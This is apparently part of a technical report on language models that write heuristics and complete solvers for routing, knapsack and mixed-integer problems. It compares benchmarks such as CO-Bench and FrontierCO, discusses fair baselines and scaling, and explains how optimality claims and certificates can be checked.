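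The same is true of a simpler improvement, adding 2-opt local search to the ants. Ye and colleagues tested this on 500 cities in *DeepACO*. With the hand-written rule, the ants' tours were 6.2% longer than LKH-3's, a smaller gap than any of the ant results on 100 cities in the table from Lv and colleagues. DeepACO, which also uses its learned scores to help the local search escape when it gets stuck, had a gap of 1.8%.

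VRPAgent, which André Hottung, Federico Berto and colleagues published in October 2025, puts the model's code inside a strong search for vehicle routing. Like AILS-II, the search repeatedly removes some customers and puts them back. The model writes one function that chooses which customers to remove and another that sets the order in which they return. The fixed program inserts each customer where it adds the least distance, then keeps or rejects the result. A genetic search improves the functions, much as in ReEvo.

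The six-point map shows why these two choices matter. Suppose the current routes are D-C-B-D, D-A-E-D and D-F-D, which total 32 km, and each vehicle holds 3 units. If the first function removes A and F, putting each back where it adds the least distance gives the optimum of 26 km. If it removes B and C, the total is 34 km when B returns first and 35.5 km when C does, so the search would normally reject either result.

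Hottung and colleagues report that VRPAgent's functions beat hand-designed methods and trained neural networks on the capacitated vehicle routing problem and two variants, using a single processor core. Those methods are much harder to beat than the 1/distance rule in an ant colony search.

### What a trivial rule would score

An evaluator could measure how much a rule contributes by comparing it with a function that gives every edge the same score, so that the ants rely on pheromone alone. Ye and colleagues started some runs from such an all-ones function, but their comparisons, like those in the later papers, use hand-written rules as the baseline.

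On the six-city map, the chances of finding the shortest tour before any pheromone builds up are easy to calculate:

| Rule | One ant | At least one of 30 ants |
|---|---|---|
| Same score for every edge | 1.7% | 40% |
| 1 / distance | 4.9% | 78% |
| 1 / distance^4 | 18.3% | 99.8% |

With 30 ants and 100 rounds, as in ReEvo's training runs, the search would almost certainly find the optimum on a map this small even with the all-ones rule, so a perfect score doesn't show whether the rule is good. Larger maps have far too many tours for 3,000 attempts to make up for a poor rule. In the test of ReEvo's reflector, for example, the poor functions produced tours more than twice the optimal length on 50 cities.

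The last row of the table points to a problem with the hand-written baseline. Raising 1/distance to the fourth power is the same as setting β to 4, and standard advice for ant colony optimisation on the travelling salesman problem is to set β between 2 and 5. The DeepACO and ReEvo experiments, which use the same implementation, leave it at 1. Some of the improvement over hand-written rules may therefore come from steeper scores, which could also be obtained by changing β. A fair comparison would also use 100 evaluations to try different exponents for the hand-written rule.

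Selection also accounts for part of the score. Each reported rule is the best of at least a dozen functions, and often several hundred, chosen by a program that measured their results. ReEvo's hints and recombination shortened tours through 100 cities by only about 3% compared with sampling functions independently and keeping the best. A reported score therefore shows that the model can write at least one good function in many attempts with exact feedback, which takes less understanding than writing a good one on the first try.

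Scores in *SimpleEvol* rise with model strength while the search and the number of attempts stay the same, which is better evidence that the model's ability matters. GPT-4.1-nano's best function estimates the rest of the tour with nearest neighbour, while GPT-5-mini's accounts for how much length a city would add if the salesman inserted it later. Insertion is also a textbook idea, so the stronger model may have learned more heuristics, combine them better, or both.

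### From small instances to large ones

The loops develop rules on small instances because each evaluation is then fast, but a rule is useful in practice only if it also works on larger instances.

The evolved rules usually stay ahead of the hand-written ones, but both get further from the optimum as instances grow. With 100 functions, AHD Agent's gap rises from 7.1% at 100 cities to 12.5% at 200, and from 4.2% at 50 orienteering places to 10.5% at 200. The search is probably part of the cause, since a fixed number of ants covers a smaller share of the possible routes on a larger map. Knapsack gaps stay below 2% at all sizes, which fits the earlier observation that a density threshold decides most items however many there are.

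Neural networks often lose more performance than written rules do on problems larger than those they were developed on. With ordinary local search, DeepACO trained on 100 cities had a gap of 3.8% on 500 cities and 6.8% on 1,000. The same network trained at the test size had gaps of 2.6% and 3.6%, while the hand-written rule had gaps of 6.0% and 7.8%. At 1,000 cities, the network trained on 100 had lost most of its advantage over the hand-written rule. On orienteering with 200 places, PathWise's rule, developed on 50 places, collected slightly more than DeepACO, as the table of average scores shows.

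Written rules don't always carry over to other problem sizes. Ye and colleagues used ReEvo to write functions that adjust the choices of existing neural networks. For the travelling salesman problem, one function per network worked at 200, 500 and 1,000 cities. For vehicle routing, the best function changed with the number of customers, so they used different functions for different sizes.

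## Models that write and run their own solver

A model with a code sandbox chooses the search method itself, whereas in the loops that evolve short rules, a person chooses it and the model writes one function. The model with the sandbox gets a problem description, some example instances and a time limit, and it may write any program, from a textbook heuristic to a few lines that pass the problem to an existing solver. The program produces the routes or packings, so the score depends on the choice of algorithm, the speed of the code and whether the program handles every instance without crashing.

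### CO-Bench: ten seconds per instance

*CO-Bench* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) sets this task on 36 problems, most from OR-Library, a long-standing archive of test instances. Three are the same as or close to the problems covered here: the travelling salesman problem, the multidimensional knapsack problem and the period vehicle routing problem, in which customers need visits on several days and the solver also chooses the days. The benchmark does not include orienteering or the assignment knapsack problem.

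For each problem, the model writes a complete program, and a separate system runs it on development instances and returns a score. The model can do this up to 64 times. Its best program then runs on hidden test instances, with a limit of ten seconds on one processor for each. The score for an instance is the smaller of the program's objective value and the reference value, divided by the larger. A tour 25% longer than the reference scores 0.8, and a crash, timeout or infeasible answer scores 0. For comparison, the researchers worked on each problem themselves for up to 30 minutes, with search engines and AI tools allowed.

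| Method | Average score | Problems with valid answers on every instance | Problems on which it beat the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 0.40 | 17% | 11% |
| o3-mini, one attempt | 0.57 | 36% | 17% |
| o3-mini, best of many separate attempts | 0.77 | 47% | 42% |
| o3-mini, repeatedly improving its best program | 0.84 | 56% | 69% |
| o3-mini in the FunSearch loop | 0.84 | 50% | 64% |
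| Researchers, 30 minutes | 0.80 | 61% | – |
| Gurobi | 0.32 | 25% | 6% |
| OR-Tools | 0.30 | 8% | 8% |

Trying many times and keeping the best program raised o3-mini's score from 0.57 for a single attempt to 0.77. Showing the model its earlier program and score added only another 0.07. The agents beat the researchers on average quality, but there were fewer problems on which all of the agents' answers were valid.

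Gurobi and OR-Tools score low mostly because of the rules of the test. After ten seconds, a solver working on a large integer program may not have found any solution, whereas a local search always has a current tour to return.

On the travelling salesman problem, Sun and colleagues followed one run of o3-mini through its 64 steps. The model first made its code faster, partly with a data structure that finds nearby cities quickly. It then added more search iterations and random changes to escape tours that no small move improves. Finally, it made its settings depend on the number of cities and added simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a longer tour early in the search. All of these techniques are decades old, and Sun and colleagues saw good engineering but no new algorithm.

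### FrontierCO: the gap to specialised solvers in 2025

*FrontierCO*, from the same group at Carnegie Mellon University, used larger instances and a time limit of one hour on one processor core. Three kinds of agent loop, all running OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote programs for eight problems. The table shows their average gaps on the travelling salesman and vehicle routing problems. The easy vehicle routing instances have 200 to 483 customers, and the hard ones have 3,000 to 30,000. The hard travelling salesman instances have 10,000 to 10 million cities.

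| Program | Travelling salesman, hard | Vehicle routing, easy | Vehicle routing, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written (LKH-3 or HGS) | 2.89% | 0.11% | 6.74% |
| FunSearch | 35.82% | 5.27% | 6.52% |
| Self-Refine | 32.00% | 3.86% | 27.50% |
| ReEvo | 37.77% | 7.16% | 10.01% |

Each gap here is the difference between the two lengths divided by the longer one. Dividing by the optimal length, as is usual, would make Self-Refine's 32% gap at least 47%, larger than the nearest-neighbour heuristic's usual gap on random maps.

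*FrontierCO* suggests that the models know many heuristics but can't reliably judge which will work, so each run picks one more or less at random. Scale may be a simpler explanation for the travelling salesman results. The agents tested their programs on maps with 1,000 cities, where comparing every pair is quick. With 10 million cities there are about 50 trillion pairs, which would take around 14 hours at a billion comparisons per second. The largest vehicle routing instance has only about 450 million pairs.

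FunSearch's program beat HGS by only 0.22 points on the hard vehicle routing instances, and tests by CVRPLib's organisers showed that HGS is a weak baseline at this size. The program inserts customers one by one, giving priority to those that would add the most extra distance if left until later, then improves the routes with several kinds of move in turn.

Across all eight problems, the human-written solvers had average gaps of about 0.3% on the easy sets and 1.7% on the hard ones. The best of the three loops, ReEvo, had average gaps of 7.3% and 19.3%. So in 2025, models with an hour of computing time per instance were still well behind the best specialised programs. They were closer on small instances, and FunSearch's program matched LKH-3, with a gap of 0.00%, on 31 small travelling salesman instances in which distances depend on the direction of travel.

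### Writing a search or stating the problem

A model can also leave the search to an existing solver and write only the variables, constraints and objective. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, compared the two approaches on 100 problems with 4,577 instances, including capacitated vehicle routing. For 58 of the problems, any solution that satisfies the constraints is acceptable, and the other 42 require the best one.

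Each model wrote solvers in three ways:

- a search of its own in Python, using only the standard library;
- a Python program that states the problem for CP-SAT, the exact solver in OR-Tools;
- a statement of the problem in MiniZinc, a language designed for this purpose, which CP-SAT then solves.

Before the final test, one automatic check tested whether the program ran and returned an answer in the right format, and another ran it on a harder instance under a time limit. A model could revise a failing program up to four times, but the checks gave the model no feedback on whether the answers were correct. The finished program had 256 seconds per instance. On optimisation problems, only an optimal answer counted as correct.

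The researchers used one prompt that asked only for a correct solver and a second that also asked for efficiency and suggested techniques such as tighter bounds. The table shows the percentage of instances solved correctly with the first prompt, then with the second.

| Approach | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own search in Python | 63.4 → 63.0 | 60.6 → 64.0 | 29.1 → 29.5 |
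| CP-SAT through Python | 70.2 → 71.1 | 71.6 → 72.2 | 43.9 → 36.5 |
| CP-SAT through MiniZinc | 52.2 → 54.1 | 54.4 → 50.8 | 30.0 → 26.9 |

All three models did best with CP-SAT through Python. MiniZinc uses the same solver, so the models probably scored lower with it because they know the language less well. But its answers were the most reliable. With the plain prompt, 92% of the answers that GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro returned through MiniZinc were correct, compared with 81% and 86% for their own searches. A hand-written search can stop at a good route that isn't optimal, while CP-SAT either proved its answer optimal for the problem as stated or ran out of time.

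The scoring favours exact solvers because a tour 0.1% longer than the optimum counts as wrong here, though it would score 0.999 in *CO-Bench*. With thousands of customers, CP-SAT would almost certainly run out of time, and a good local search would be far more useful. The advice in the title therefore applies mainly to instances small enough for a solver to prove its answer optimal.

Models also have difficulty stating a problem correctly. Wang and colleagues examined 750 wrong answers from the twelve problems where CP-SAT programs most often solved the wrong problem. In 38% of them, the model had left out a constraint from a long description. Another 36% came from a mismatch between the program's output and what the checker required, which is partly a flaw in the benchmark. In 10%, the model misread a special value in the data, such as a zero that marks something other than a missing road.

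The remaining 16% came from recall. For example, models treated the travelling purchaser problem as a tour through every market, although the buyer visits only as many as she needs. Familiarity with a textbook problem can therefore lower a score as well as raise it.

### The heuristic trap

Wang and colleagues use the term "heuristic trap" for cases where a model, asked for speed, adds a shortcut that makes the program wrong. This could happen in the earlier vehicle routing example, where three vehicles drive less in total than two. The orders exactly fill two vehicles, so a model might limit the solver to two. CP-SAT would then return routes totalling 35.5 km and prove them optimal, although three vehicles need only 32 km. The proof would be correct for two vehicles, but the original problem had no such limit.

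The researchers found six such patterns by comparing the programs from the two prompts:

| Pattern | Approach | Share of programs |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds that the model has not proved | CP-SAT through Python | 13.5% |
| A weaker formulation, such as Miller, Tucker and Zemlin's for tours | CP-SAT through Python | 4.0% |
| Starting values that the model's own code calculates | CP-SAT through Python | 19.5% |
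| A search that skips some possibilities without reporting it | Own search | 16.2% |
| Searching for a fixed target value instead of the best one | CP-SAT through MiniZinc | 0.7% |
| Extra constraints that overload the solver | CP-SAT through MiniZinc | 29.1% |

The efficiency prompt reduced DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy the most. When the model used CP-SAT through Python, the share of instances it solved correctly fell by 7.4 points, and the share of its returned answers that were correct fell from 83.9% to 67.8%. For the two stronger models, the share of instances solved correctly changed by at most 3.6 points in either direction. The median speedup was small, at 1.03 to 1.12 times. Among instances solved both with and without the efficiency prompt, 40% to 63% took longer with it when the programs were written in Python, whether or not they used CP-SAT.

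The patterns are less harmful than the word "trap" suggests. With the efficiency prompt, the average share of correct answers on the problems concerned rose in 12 of the 16 combinations of pattern and model. For unproved bounds, it rose by 2.8 points for GPT-5.3-Codex, whose bounds were usually true, and fell by 6.7 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, whose bounds were often false. The largest loss, 33 points for programs that search for a fixed target, comes from only two problems.

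The models in this experiment also had little chance to catch their own mistakes, because they could revise at most four times and got no feedback on correctness. An agent that can compare its program with an exhaustive search on small instances should notice that an extra vehicle sometimes helps.

### Open problems in late 2026

Newer models did much better at designing algorithms. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) tested a general-purpose model on three standard areas of operations research (OR). The test used 34 instances of inventory problems, 13 of queueing problems and 3,393 of assortment problems, in which a shop decides which products to offer. It included none of the four problems in this report. The study distinguishes between asking a model to solve one instance and asking it for an algorithm that handles any instance of the same kind.

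In a smaller experiment from July 2026, *Fable 5 vs. GPT-5.6 Sol on an NP-Hard Problem*, Azam instead gave both models a network design task from a 2018 student hackathon, planning a fibre network for Grenoble. Claude Fable 5 found the best solution and was the most consistent. The models probably could not look up a finished algorithm for this problem as easily as one for the travelling salesman. But Azam had already written about the benchmark, and its code and prompts are public, so it isn't a perfect test of an unseen problem.

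The most striking results came from MIPLIB, the standard library of mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers and others may be fractions. According to ojAlgo's *MIP Benchmark* (2026), a MIPLIB instance counts as "easy" if at least one leading solver can solve it within an hour, and some instances have never been solved. Size is a poor guide to difficulty. In ojAlgo's preliminary tests, no solver solved every instance in a set of 148 with at most 1,000 variables and 1,000 constraints.

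In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization* (23 November 2026), Rybin reported giving GPT-6.2 Astra ten open MIPLIB instances. One agent worked on each instance, for about 30 minutes on average. The prompt contained the objective and constraints and told the agent to find and prove the best possible lower and upper bounds using its own specialised algorithms. The agents' programs combined heuristics, searches through cases and mathematical arguments, and used open-source solvers for linear subproblems. Rybin ran similar tests on three libraries of other kinds of optimisation problem.

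Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) gives details of five MIPLIB runs:

- **assign1-10-4:** the agent proved the optimum in 11 minutes.
- **bppc6-06**, a packing problem: it proved in 20 minutes that a solution with the value 208 is optimal. Gurobi had found that solution in December 2019, after about 11 hours on 48 threads, but had not proved it optimal.
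- **bab3**, a vehicle routing problem that also involves organising work teams: it proved the optimum in 34 minutes. The instance has 393,800 variables and 23,069 constraints.
- **momentum3:** it found a better solution and a tighter bound in 150 minutes, but no proof of optimality.
- **comp12-2idx:** it made no progress in 150 minutes.

None of the five is a plain travelling salesman, capacitated vehicle routing, knapsack or orienteering problem, but bab3 and bppc6-06 are close relatives.

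According to Rybin, Anthropic had reported similar results on MIPLIB two weeks earlier. Anthropic used 300 agents of Claude Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), while Rybin's runs used a single agent per instance.

Rybin concludes that one agent outperforms all human-designed software at finding and proving optima within 30 to 60 minutes. The results support this best for general solvers such as Gurobi, which have to work on any integer program. An agent can write a program for one instance and use structure that a general solver doesn't recognise. Specialists also use a problem's structure when they build a program like Concorde, so a direct comparison on the four problems would set the agent against Concorde and the best vehicle routing solvers. The choice of instances also matters, because Rybin picked ones on which existing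 software had failed and left out those that such software solves in minutes.

### What solving an open instance tests

A solved instance can reflect recall, engineering, invention or proof, and the experiments differ in which of these they require.

**Recall.** Rybin let the agent search the internet and chose instances whose optimum was not published on the benchmark sites, but a few of these optima were already in the research literature. An agent that found such a value would only have to confirm it. To measure recall, an evaluator could run the same agent without internet access and on new instances with the same structure.

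Every experiment in this section requires engineering skill, because the model's code must work and run fast enough. *CO-Bench* measures this skill most directly, because its time limit is short and its problems have well-known heuristics. The run on the travelling salesman problem improved mainly through faster code and better settings.

In 2025, *FrontierCO* found that the agents' programs relied mostly on simulated annealing and on removing and rebuilding parts of a solution, and it found none that went beyond known methods. The MIPLIB results are better evidence of invention, since decades-old heuristics alone would not have closed instances that had been open for years. But a new argument for one instance may not lead to a method that works on others. An evaluator could test this by freezing the agent's program and running it on similar instances the agent has not seen.

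*CO-Bench* and *FrontierCO* score only the quality of solutions. Rybin's prompt also asked for bounds, so the agent had to prove that no better solution existed. For bppc6-06, the solution had been known for almost seven years, and the agent's only contribution was proving it optimal.

### Checking an optimum when there is no reference

Checking a claimed optimum means checking both the solution and the bound, and the bound is harder to check. But a checker doesn't have to repeat the search if the solver also provides a certificate, a record of why no better solution exists.

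The five customer prices that proved 26 km optimal on the six-point vehicle routing map are a very short certificate, because a checker only has to compare 25 routes with them. A solver that splits an instance into cases needs a longer certificate, with a bound for each case and evidence that the cases cover every possibility. The team that solved the 85,900-point chip layout published a certificate of this kind and a program that checks it.

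Rounding can make a certificate wrong even when its logic is right. Solvers usually treat a variable as a whole number if it is within about a millionth of one, and they allow tiny violations of constraints. Suppose a constraint says that a van can carry at most 1,000,000 · y units, where y is 1 if the company hires the van and 0 if not. With y = 0.000001, the solver counts the van as not hired but still lets it carry one unit. Calculating with exact fractions removes this error.

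*Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (Fischetti, 2026) shows how such checks work on instances without reference solutions. The task is to find the smallest set of contradictory requirements in an integer program that has no solution. The lower and upper bounds met on about half of 30 competition instances, so the answers to those were optimal. Exact certificates then confirmed both bounds on 12 instances. On another, they showed that the standard checker had accepted a wrong answer, because the requirements it had judged contradictory had a solution in exact arithmetic.

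When an agent proves optimality with a program it wrote itself, the proof needs further checks, because a bug that skips one case can give a false optimum. The heuristic trap can have the same effect, since an unproved limit on the number of vehicles can look like an ordinary part of the proof. An evaluator can run the program on small instances, where an exhaustive search gives the true optimum, or have someone write a second program independently. The evaluator can also keep searching for better solutions, since finding one disproves the claimed bound. For the strongest assurance, the agent can write its argument in a language such as Lean, so that a computer checks every step.

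A new record on an open instance needs no proof of optimality, because it only has to be feasible and better than the previous best. Language models have already contributed to such records on CVRPLib, where the winners of the XL contest had one rewrite parts of AILS-II. But the team also used a great deal of computing time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the model's code. Running the original AILS-II for the same time would show this.
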